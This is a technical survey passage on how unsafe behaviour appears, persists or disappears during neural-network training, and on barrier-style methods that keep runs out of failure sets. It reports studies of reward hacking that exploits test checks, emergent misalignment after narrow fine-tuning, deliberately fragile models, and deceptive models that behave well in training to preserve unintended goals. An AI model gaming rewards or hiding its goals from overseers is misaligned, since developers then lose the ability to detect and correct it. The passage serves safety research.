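Early in training, it is uncertain where a network will end up. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. Copies made after the first two or three passes through the data ended in the same basin, meaning the error stayed low along the straight line between them, while copies made earlier ended in different basins.

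In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a network with a copy whose parameters they had changed by about 10⁻⁷, training both on the same data in the same order. For the image classifier VGG-16, when they made the change before roughly iteration 2,500, the copy ended up in a different loss valley and disagreed with the original on many test images. Later changes had far less effect. For ResNet-20, the transition came between iterations 100 and 500.

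A change of 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so during the chaotic phase, even knowing the exact starting point and data may not be enough to predict which valley a run will reach. To estimate the probability of entering a failure set in one of those valleys, a developer would need to train many times. Both experiments used small image classifiers, so it is unclear how long this phase lasts in a large language model.

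### Whether behaviour changes during a spike

High loss means that a model predicts its training data badly, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from Rosenfeld and Risteski, who showed an image classifier a plain sky-coloured block at each stage of training. As the oscillation grew, the model's probability for "aeroplane" swung up and down from one step to the next.

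In language models, the effect of a loss spike seems to depend on how long it lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier K2 model, says that the model's developers let training continue through a narrow spike but rolled back wide ones because these sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

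*BioMatrix* (2026) found no lasting harm from loss spikes in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters trained on biological data and text. The loss on held-out data was essentially the same at checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. This shows that the models recovered their predictive accuracy, but the comparison does not cover the spike itself or test whether some behaviour changed even though the loss did not.

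Nobody appears to have published a measurement of refusals, deception or any other safety property on a checkpoint saved during a spike. One obstacle is that developers save checkpoints too rarely. If they save one every 1,000 steps, the chance of catching a spike that lasts five steps is 0.5%. They could solve this by having their spike-detection software save the parameters as soon as the loss jumps.

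Watching for loss spikes would miss some changes in behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed Pythia 160M, a small language model, on a task of choosing between two names to complete a sentence. Early in training, the model's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered. Over the same period, between steps 1,000 and 5,000, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 to 2.80, decreasing at each successive checkpoint measured. If accuracy below chance counts as failure, this run entered and left the failure set while its loss was falling.

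## Language models whose safety is measured during training

A training log records the loss at every step but not how the model behaves, so to find out whether a language model becomes unsafe during training, researchers have to run it at many points and count the harmful outputs. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. The count rose and then fell in some runs, rose and stayed high in others, and never rose in the rest.

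### Plotting harm against training steps

The usual method is to save a checkpoint every few steps, give each checkpoint the same test prompts, and have a classifier or a second language model judge the answers. The share of harmful answers estimates the alarm function a(Q) at that checkpoint. The estimate is poor for rare failures, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts still has a 5% chance of giving none in 3,000. It also doesn't cover the steps between checkpoints.

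*Countdown-Code* (2026) illustrates the second problem. It measures reward hacking in the original model, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and again after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task that the developers intended, here by exploiting the tests that check a program. On a set of programming problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Measurements at these three points can show that the rate rose, but they would miss a rise and fall within either stage.

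Reinforcement learning provides denser data because the model produces outputs at every step, and researchers can score all of them. These outputs can also do damage during training, as in the September 2026 incident. However, the prompts and parameters both change from step to step, so averaging over 50 steps mixes results from 50 different models and can blur a short excursion into an unsafe region.

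### A rise that start and end points miss

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used both methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps to stop giving harmful answers. In most runs the reward came from Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored all 76,800 outputs of each run for measurement only.

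In the main Llama run, Qwen3Guard labelled 10.3% of the responses to harmful prompts as unsafe during the first 50 steps and 3.0% during the last 150. Responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev confidently classified as safe also fell, from 1.48% of all responses to harmful prompts to 0.54%. This was a smaller proportional drop, so they grew from 14% to 18% of the responses Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe.

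These percentages understate how much the early steps matter. About 100 of the 256 responses at each step were to harmful prompts, so the first 50 steps produced roughly 530 unsafe responses and the last 150 only about 460. The true numbers may be lower, because when two people checked outputs from two similar runs, they settled on the label "harmful" for only 13% of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed.

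Comparing the first 50 steps with the last 150 leaves out the 100 steps in between, when a lot can change. Lee and colleagues also tested checkpoints on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a larger benchmark. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in four of the Llama runs.

| Source of the reward on harmful prompts | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability (main run) | 28.7% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
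| WildGuard, an open classifier | 28.7% | 38.3% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| Jev, with uncertain cases sent to GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 51.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 28.7% | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

In the last run, the attack success rate more than doubled and then collapsed. A developer who tested only the first and last models would see an improvement from 28.7% to 7.7%. The scored training outputs also show only an improvement, with the unsafe share falling from 20.9% in the early window to 13.2% in the late one, because the worst stretch came between the two windows, shortly after step 100. Training with the same reward but a different random seed gave an attack success rate of 4.0% at step 100. Lee and colleagues could not determine whether GPT-4o mini's verdicts, the seed, or both caused the collapse.

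These results give a rough estimate of occupancy. We define the failure set as all parameter settings with an attack success rate above 35%, a threshold we chose after seeing the results. Of the 15 Llama runs, none was in the set at the start, three (20%) were in it at step 100, and none was in it at step 200 or 300. Occupancy rose and then fell, as in the one-parameter Langevin example. But the 15 runs used different rewards and settings, so 20% is not the occupancy probability of any single training procedure.

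The shape of the curve can also depend on how safety is measured. When Lee and colleagues rounded the probability from their judge, Jev, to a reward of 0 or 1, attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% by the end of both runs. But the harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other.

### Reward hacking that stays or returns

In those runs, the reward penalised harm, though imperfectly. When training rewards the failure itself, it can keep a model in the failure set.

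*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward gave separate credit for searching, for citing sources and for using the right format. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions that the model answered exactly right had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. The paper dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, which seems inconsistent with the drop already visible at step 1,000. The gap between the two measures rose and never closed.

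The developers first suspected the limit on output length, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416 after they doubled it. *What Broke & Why* takes this as proof that the reward was the root cause, but the recurrence only rules out the length limit as a sufficient explanation.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that the models first hacked the reward, then solved the problems legitimately, and then went back to hacking. If a study had stopped in the second phase, the hacking would have appeared to end on its own.

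It suggests that the models returned to hacking because legitimate solutions earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them legitimately and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still did. The experimenters then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. Lowering this cap from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking earlier. The region of parameter space that the models leave and re-enter therefore depends on how much reward each strategy currently earns, which changes during the run.

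### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked misalignment during training with a main score based on 44 prompts. Misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. Insecure code rose above its normal level before the broader symptoms did. When the researchers trained a misaligned model on secure code, its main score returned to normal within 35 steps, but some other measures took much longer. A run can therefore leave the failure set of one alarm function while still inside that of another.

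*Persona Features* changed the training data to realign the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines whether a developer could have stopped training before misalignment appeared. It fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on insecure code for 40 steps and tested about eight checkpoints per run. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint was still aligned and had at least 90% of the skill. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned the whole task by step 8, so misalignment appeared when further training brought no measured benefit. Misalignment rose late in these runs, and 40 steps are too few to tell whether it would eventually fall.

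In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to see whether training could reach a different local minimum, with the same loss but without the misalignment. They found no convincing run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the success of early stopping, which accepts a slightly higher loss in exchange for safety. A safe minimum may still exist, because a few schedules explore only a tiny part of the parameter space.

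More training can also undo an apparent success. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed misalignment by constraining a small set of internal features. The effect held for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned after several passes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how much any of these curves will generalise. Its models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, but this depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. When the experimenters standardised these properties without changing the data's meaning, the cycles reappeared. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth throughout, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. A change of formatting or style between two datasets could therefore be mistaken for a permanent change in the model.

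In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the loss on harmful examples before and after ordinary instruction tuning. They found a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99, much higher than for most other kinds of data, and conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. But if the loss on every harmful example fell by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, even though the model would assign a higher probability to all of that harmful text. The 35-step recovery in *Persona Features* is stronger evidence that a safe setting of the weights remains nearby.

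### Why drift can grow with the fourth power of time

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. If safety depends on a few directions out of billions, the first fine-tuning step for an unrelated task should hardly touch them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even if the first step misses these directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path into them.

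They measure the damage by how much the average log-probability of ideal responses has fallen, which they call the alignment loss. Assuming that the starting model gives these responses perfectly, the alignment loss starts at zero with zero slope. For a small move Δ it is therefore about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the curvature of the alignment loss at the start. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

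1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of the curvature in F lies in a small number of sensitive directions.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions at the start.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, has a component in those directions of at least γ, weighted by the square root of F.

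Under gradient flow the velocity is −g, and differentiating once more gives an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t the run has therefore moved by

Δ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, so the movement there is about γt²/2 in weighted units. The alignment loss is half the square of this, or

γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Conversely, halfway to the time at which the alignment loss reaches a given limit, it is only a sixteenth of the limit. A developer who checks at that point would see almost nothing wrong. (The published formula has a further factor λ for the smallest sensitive curvature. The proof doesn't produce it, because γ already includes the curvature.)

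A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy and the alignment loss be 50y², so that alignment is sensitive only to y. Fine-tuning starts at (0, 0), and the first step changes only x. Under gradient flow, x = sinh t and y = 1 − cosh t, so the alignment loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.0201 at t = 0.2 and 0.329 at t = 0.4. Each doubling of the time multiplies the alignment loss by about 16.

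The general proof is weaker than this example suggests. Condition 2 allows the gradient a small component in the sensitive directions, which dominates at very short times. If we add 0.05y to the fine-tuning loss in the example, the alignment loss grows only about fivefold between t = 0.01 and t = 0.02.

A second gap in the proof is that the approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ can be wrong by an amount proportional to |Δ|³. The run moves a distance proportional to t along the insensitive directions, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The proof subtracts the error from the t⁴ term, so the lower bound is negative for small t, where the approximation should be most accurate.

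The law holds in the simplest case, where F is exactly zero along g. The alignment loss is never negative, so its leading term cannot be of order t³, which would make the loss negative on one side of the starting point. The leading term is then of order t⁴, but it also includes the curvature of the model's log-probabilities along g, which can strengthen the drift or cancel it. Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but their proof does not establish that.

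### What the fine-tuning experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and then had another language model rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the scores after training all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
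| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 items of bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on a hundred maths problems damaged Qwen's safety almost as much as training on bad medical advice did, but it did far less damage to LLaMA's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LLaMA results contradict this. LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.10 after training on either summaries or maths problems with LoRA, which adjusts small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

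They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the directions that F marks as sensitive. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most risky datasets from the benign ones. It failed for one specially selected set of ordinary instructions and showed no clear relation to harm under LoRA.

To check the first condition, they estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. But if each response supplies one gradient, the estimate can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many the true matrix has. Part of the concentration therefore comes from the sample size. They did not measure γ because it required too much computation.

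None of these experiments tests whether the exponent is 4, because all the harm scores come from finished models. A test would need many early checkpoints. The law predicts a straight line with slope 4 when the logarithm of the alignment loss is plotted against the logarithm of time. The late onset in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fits a fourth-power curve, but it fits many other accelerating curves equally well.

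### One step from failure

Under the fourth-power law, the damage starts slowly. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that some models pass every test of their behaviour and still become misaligned after a single gradient step on harmless data.

A model is aligned, in this definition, if it produces none of the input-output pairs on a forbidden list. It is robust to a given dataset if it is still aligned after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size. The theorem states that no black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can certify robustness, even with unlimited access to the model.

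The proof uses the fact that different parameters can compute the same function. If two linear layers produce W₂W₁x for an input x, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. A⁻¹ and A cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. With enough spare hidden units, some choice of A makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output after the next training step. The number of forbidden outputs that can be hidden this way grows in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

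A two-layer linear model with one weight per layer returns its input unchanged when (w₁, w₂) is either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). After one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error for a single example, with input 1 and correct output 1.1, the first model returns 1.02 for that input and the second returns 2.00. If outputs above 1.5 are forbidden, the second model was one step from the failure set, but comparing the two models' outputs before the step could not have revealed this.

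Measuring the curvature would have revealed the instability here. A step size of 0.1 is stable only up to a sharpness of 20, and the sharpness is about 1.9 for the first model and 100 for the second. The jump comes from the same instability that causes loss spikes.

The theorem requires spare hidden units and some mild technical conditions. It shows only that fragile models exist, not how often ordinary training produces them. Its definition of robustness is also very strict, because a large enough step can ruin almost any model. The stronger part of the result is that a robust model and a fragile one can be indistinguishable from the outside.

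Bakman and colleagues then deliberately built fragile language models. They report that these models passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty, but failed after one harmless update. Larger models could have more of these hidden failures. This confirms that the effect is possible in real networks, but it isn't evidence about models that weren't designed to be fragile. It also means that a clean result at one checkpoint on a harm curve puts no limit on the harm at the next.

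### Regions that would hold a run

A deceptive model would be harder to detect than any of these, and perhaps impossible to train away. Such a model has a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that training does not change that goal.

If a deceptive model does as well in training as an aligned one, there is no energy gap between them, and no gradient leads out of the failure set. A training run that enters the set stays there, so the probability of being in it at the end equals the probability of ever having entered it. Even a small risk per step therefore adds up over a long training run.

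Sceptics reply that training would rarely reach such a region. They base this on the order in which a model acquires four properties it must have: pursuing goals, caring about outcomes beyond the current training episode, understanding what its developers want, and knowing that it is in training.

The argument begins with pre-training on text, where the loss scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by giving up accuracy now for an advantage later. Knowledge of its own training also does little to help it predict ordinary text.

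The sceptics also point out that a model needs both long-range goals and knowledge that it is in training to become deceptive. If it has neither, a small increase in one brings no benefit, and gradient descent follows only immediate benefits.

Finally, a pre-trained model already has concepts of following instructions and respecting ethical limits. When fine-tuning gives it goals, examples in which a wrong goal leads to worse behaviour should push it towards the concept its developers intended. On this view, the model acquires the right goal before it has any long-range goal to protect.

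A small model shows what the second step depends on. Let s be how much the model knows about its training and g how far its goals reach, both at least zero. Deception lowers the loss by sg, and each property has a small cost b per unit:

J(s, g) = −sg + b(s + g)

Under gradient flow, s changes at the rate g − b and g at the rate s − b. If both start at zero, the gradient pushes them back down, as the sceptics claim. But if something else keeps s above b, g starts to rise from zero. This could happen if knowing about its situation helps a model with its tasks. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a model learns about its training before fine-tuning has given it the right goal.

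The third step needs training examples that distinguish a right goal from a wrong one, and a reward that scores them correctly. *What Broke & Why* describes a case without such a reward, in which accuracy fell while the model improved at what was rewarded. The sceptics reasonably treat reward hacking as a separate problem, since a model can hack its reward without hiding anything, but their argument relies on the same corrections.

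Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable those corrections are. The human check found ten harmful responses among those that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger language models each caught only one, the same one. Ten examples are few, and the two human annotators often disagreed with each other. Still, when several judges miss the same harmful responses, replacing one judge with another does not correct the error.

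Neither side can settle the question with harm curves. If a run produced a deceptive model, its harm curve would look like those of the best runs in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, falling early and staying low.

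## Methods that keep the run out of the failure set

A developer who can measure the alarm a(Q) during training can also use it to steer the run. The developer can change the direction of descent, add a penalty near the boundary, choose the start and step sizes carefully, or calculate every setting the run could reach. These methods are meant to stop the run from ever entering the failure set, whereas Oberman's bound limits the probability of being in it at each moment.

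### Safe gradient flow

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, take ordinary gradient flow and change its velocity only when the run is closing in on a forbidden region too fast. Let v be the new velocity, and call α − a(Q) the margin, which is positive outside the failure set except on its edge, where it is zero. The alarm may rise no faster than a constant c times the margin:

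∇a·v ≤ c(α − a)

Among all velocities that obey this rule, the method picks the one closest to ordinary descent, −∇J. If −∇J already obeys the rule, nothing changes. Otherwise the closest permitted velocity lies straight back along ∇a, so it has the form v = −∇J − u∇a. Putting this into the rule with an equals sign and solving for u gives

u = (−∇a·∇J − c(α − a)) / |∇a|²

with u = 0 whenever the right-hand side is negative.

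The margin now shrinks at a rate of at most c times its own size, so at time t it is at least e^(−ct) times its starting value. It never reaches zero, so a run that starts outside the failure set stays outside. If the run starts inside, the excess of a over α shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The loss still falls at a rate of at least |v|² everywhere outside the set. Allibhoy and Cortés call such a method "anytime" because a developer can stop it at any moment and have a safe setting. The proof assumes ∇a is nonzero on the boundary.

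Unlike ordinary gradient flow, safe gradient flow keeps a run out of a bounded failure set from every start outside it.

Discrete steps need a separate check. Suppose the failure set is a disc and the margin is the distance to its edge. The graph of the alarm then lies below its tangent planes, so a step of hv raises the alarm by at most h∇a·v. The new margin is therefore at least (1 − hc) times the old one, and the run stays outside the disc for every step size up to 1/c. If the alarm curves upwards, a long step can cross the boundary, and the developer has to take shorter steps or keep extra distance from the failure set.

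### A run that gets stuck

A run that stays outside the failure set may not reach the minimum. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + κy²) and the failure set is the disc of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0). Gradient flow from (1, 1) misses the disc at κ = 1 and crosses it at κ = 10. At (0.6, 0), the rightmost point of the disc, the descent direction points straight into the disc, so the permitted velocity is zero and the run stops.

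Whether this matters depends on what happens just beside that point. At (0.6, s), with s small, descent has the direction (−0.6, −κs), and the edge of the disc runs along (−10s, 1). The speed along the edge is the inner product of the two:

6s − κs

When κ is below 6, this has the same sign as s, so the run slides away from the stopping point, around the disc and on to the minimum. When κ is above 6, the run slides back to the stopping point and stays there.

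The same calculation works for a ball of any radius r whose centre is at distance D from the minimum. If the curvature is 1 in the direction of the ball and κ across it, the threshold is

κ = 1 + D/r

The obstacles that trap a run are therefore large and close to the minimum. A run that starts at (1, 1) with κ = 5 and a large c meets the disc, slides along its edge for about half a unit of time, and continues to the minimum. With κ = 10, it stops at (0.6, 0) instead, where the loss is 0.18.

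Above the threshold, a run gets past the disc only if it meets the edge far enough round from the stopping point. The table gives the required angle, measured at the disc's centre from the stopping point, and how much a stuck run's loss would have to increase for it to reach that angle.

| κ | Angle needed to get past | Climb in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 7 | 34° | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 56° | 0.009 |
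| 100 | 87° | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 89.7° | 4.9 |

When κ is only slightly too large, noise can carry a stuck run uphill. But Brownian noise also breaks the guarantee that the run stays out of the failure set. A run that touches the edge of the set also crosses it, because a finite push can't cancel the random motion.

With more parameters, the run gets stuck behind a ball only if the curvature is above the threshold in every direction across it. A single flat direction lets the run get around the ball, and neural networks have many. But if the unsafe behaviour depends on only k directions, moving in the others can't take the run around the failure set, so the curvature condition applies only to the k − 1 of those k directions that lie across it.

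Robotics researchers Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) found the same threshold for a different method in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*. They combine the loss and all the obstacles into one artificial landscape and descend on that. For round obstacles, they prove that a suitable landscape has no false minimum if κ < 1 + D/r. For elliptical obstacles, κ in this condition is multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the obstacle function, so the condition is harder to meet for flatter obstacles. In a simulation with a disc of radius 2 centred at (−4, 0), where the threshold is 3, the run got stuck at κ = 3. When they moved the disc to (0, −4), on the steep axis, the run reached the minimum although κ was still too large for the theorem. This is because, as calculated above, a run behind that disc can slide off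 in the flat direction at any κ.

Other barrier methods also have this problem. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that controllers of this type can create stable stopping points on the boundary of the unsafe set, even for a linear system with one convex obstacle. Some also have stopping points in the interior of the safe region. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives a modified program that removes all the interior stopping points but only some of those on the boundary. Safe gradient flow stops in the interior only where the gradient of the loss is zero.

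Remedies for the boundary points exist in special cases. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) corrects the direction of descent so that it works for every quadratic loss with elliptical obstacles, without measuring curvature. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic and nobody knows the outline of its failure set, so it is unclear how much of this applies to training one.

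### Log barriers

A log barrier changes the loss instead of the velocity. The developer picks a strength η > 0 and minimises

J(Q) − η log(α − a(Q))

The second term goes to infinity as the margin goes to zero. Its gradient is η∇a/(α − a), so it again pushes the run against ∇a, but this push never switches off completely.

Gradient flow never raises the new loss, and rearranging that fact gives

margin at time t ≥ (starting margin) × e^(−(J(Q₀) − J(Q*))/η)

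The run therefore never enters the failure set, though it may come extremely close. From (1, 1) at κ = 10 with η = 0.1, the guaranteed factor is e^(−55).

With η = 0.01, the permanent push from the disc at (0.5, 0) moves the final setting from the origin to about (−0.024, 0). It also makes trapping slightly more likely. The stopping point on the right moves out to x = 0.616, which is 0.116 from the disc's centre, and using 0.116 in place of the radius lowers the threshold for trapping from κ = 6 to κ = 5.3. A smaller η reduces both effects but lets the run come closer to the disc's edge.

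The barrier's curvature grows without limit near the boundary, so no fixed step size works everywhere. If |∇a| never exceeds G, a step shorter than the margin divided by 2G uses up at most half the margin. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) addresses the realistic case in which the developer has only noisy measurements of how close the run is to the boundary. According to the survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), their method keeps the iterates safe with high probability if the run starts safe and follows prescribed rules for step sizes and sampling.

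### A safe start

Barriers need a start outside the failure set. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, prove that a safe start can also decide whether training finishes in a reasonable time. Their problem has no forbidden set. They minimise

F(Q) = J(Q) + γp(Q)

where p(Q) measures the risk of a rare catastrophe and γ is roughly 1/p at the optimum, so that neither term drowns the other. For an optimum with a risk of one in a million, γ is about a million.

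They consider a sequence of such problems, numbered by a rarity level n, in which the risk at the optimum shrinks like e^(−In) for some I > 0. A starting point is safe if its risk shrinks at least as fast on an exponential scale.

Their first theorem covers convex problems that meet some further regularity conditions. If stochastic gradient descent starts at a safe point and has efficient gradient estimates, it gets within any chosen percentage of the optimal F, with any chosen probability below 1, using a number of samples that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The estimates are efficient if the relative error of the risk gradient also grows more slowly than any exponential in n. This usually requires importance sampling, which draws catastrophic cases more often than they really occur and then reweights them.

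The proof shows that, with the chosen probability, the whole run stays where F is less than twice its starting value. The first step size is at most 1/(2L), where L is the largest curvature in that region, and the minibatches are large enough to keep the noise small. The run is therefore unlikely ever to enter a failure set in which F is always at least twice its starting value.

The second theorem says that a safe start can't be dropped in general, and its example uses exact gradients. The two parameters x and y must be at least zero, so descent projects any negative value back to zero, and

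F(x, y) = x² + y + eⁿe^(−x−y)

The optimum is (½, n − ½), and the start is (n/4, 0), where the risk is e^(−n/4) instead of e^(−n). The step sizes may stay constant or shrink in any way. At n = 20, the slope in y at the start is about −3.3 million, so a first step of size 0.01 moves y to about 33,000. The slope back is only 1, so the return takes more than 3 million steps. If the first step size is below e^(−10), about 1/22,000, x moves towards the optimum so slowly that it needs at least 2,200 steps. At n = 40, this minimum rises to 48 million steps.

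The gradients contain no noise, so the landscape alone causes this failure. It slows training because the long jump leaves the run very far from a useful setting, but a catastrophe is practically impossible after the jump.

With noise, the gradient estimates must also be efficient. The third theorem shows that otherwise even a run with a safe start can need exponentially many samples. Lam and Meesena tested a safe start and importance sampling on a portfolio of ten assets, minimising the average loss in the worst 1 in 100,000 cases. With both, all runs succeeded at one of the six step sizes, 98% succeeded at another, and none succeeded at the other four. If either was missing, no run succeeded at any step size.

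They also trained a small neural network to tell gamma rays from cosmic rays while keeping its answers stable under random changes to the input. For the unsafe start, they trained on accuracy alone, which gave 84.5% accuracy but kept only 64.6% of correct answers stable. For the safe start, they changed only the bias of one class in the same network, so that it gave the same answer for nearly every input. This lowered accuracy to 66.5% and raised stability to 99.2%.

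The targets were accuracy above 80% and stability of at least 99%. Stochastic gradient descent met both at two step sizes from the safe start and at none from the unsafe start. Adam met both at three step sizes from the safe start and at two from the unsafe start. The safe start did better, but only narrowly. At a step size of 10⁻⁷, stochastic gradient descent reached 80.5% accuracy and 99.0% stability from the safe start, compared with 79.5% and 98.6% from the unsafe start. The equivalent for a language model would be to start with one that refuses nearly everything and train it to be useful.

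### Enclosing every setting the run could reach

A developer can compute a region that must contain the run instead of steering it. For convex losses, a simple example is the overlap of the starting sublevel set and the ball around the minimiser. For neural networks, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) tracks an interval for each parameter alongside the ordinary run. Together, the intervals form a box containing every parameter setting the run could have reached if an attacker had altered the training data within stated limits. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, and to differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one example.

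If no box touches the failure set, no such attack can make the run enter it, even for one step. But the boxes tend to grow too fast to give this guarantee. If an interval method bounds the parameter and the gradient separately, one step of size h along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the interval's width by 1 + hλ, because the method combines the highest parameter value with the lowest gradient even though the two can't occur together. The true spread is multiplied by 1 − hλ, so it shrinks for small steps.

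With κ = 10, a step size of 0.01 and a start known to within 0.001 in each coordinate, gradient descent from (1, 1) misses the disc of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5) by about 0.22. The box passes the disc safely at first, but by step 60 its half-width in y has grown from 0.001 to 0.3 and it touches the disc from below. The certificate therefore fails, even though every possible run is far from the disc. With clipped gradients, the box grows by at most a fixed amount per step instead of exponentially, but this growth still adds up over a long training run.

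### Constraints in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping an expected cost C, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit d. The usual method subtracts u times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier u after each update:

u ← max(0, u + K(C − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. It rises only while the cost is above the limit. If u starts at zero and has to end at some u* > 0, the violations must add up to at least u*/K over the run, even if the final policy respects the limit.

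The multiplier u also reacts late, so the constrained quantity oscillates around its limit. For example, suppose the loss is ½(x − 2)², x must stay at or below 1, and u changes at the rate x − 1 but never falls below 0. Starting from x = 0 and u = 0, the run crosses the limit at t = 0.69, peaks at x = 1.55 and doesn't return to the limit until t = 4.3. It then undershoots and crosses the limit again.

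Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, measured this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In one task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons, and the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments they tried. A larger K made the swings smaller and faster, but very large values reduced reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes.

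Their remedy comes from control engineering. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated violation, so they add one term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to rising cost. The proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tested on the button task, while the robot kept earning high reward. The rising-cost term also removed the overshoot, because it acts before the cost reaches the limit.

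In the small example above, a proportional term of strength 3 lowers the peak from 1.55 to 1.22. The total violation falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, which is exactly u*/K. The accumulated part still has to reach u*, so the proportional term makes the violations shallower but does not eliminate them.

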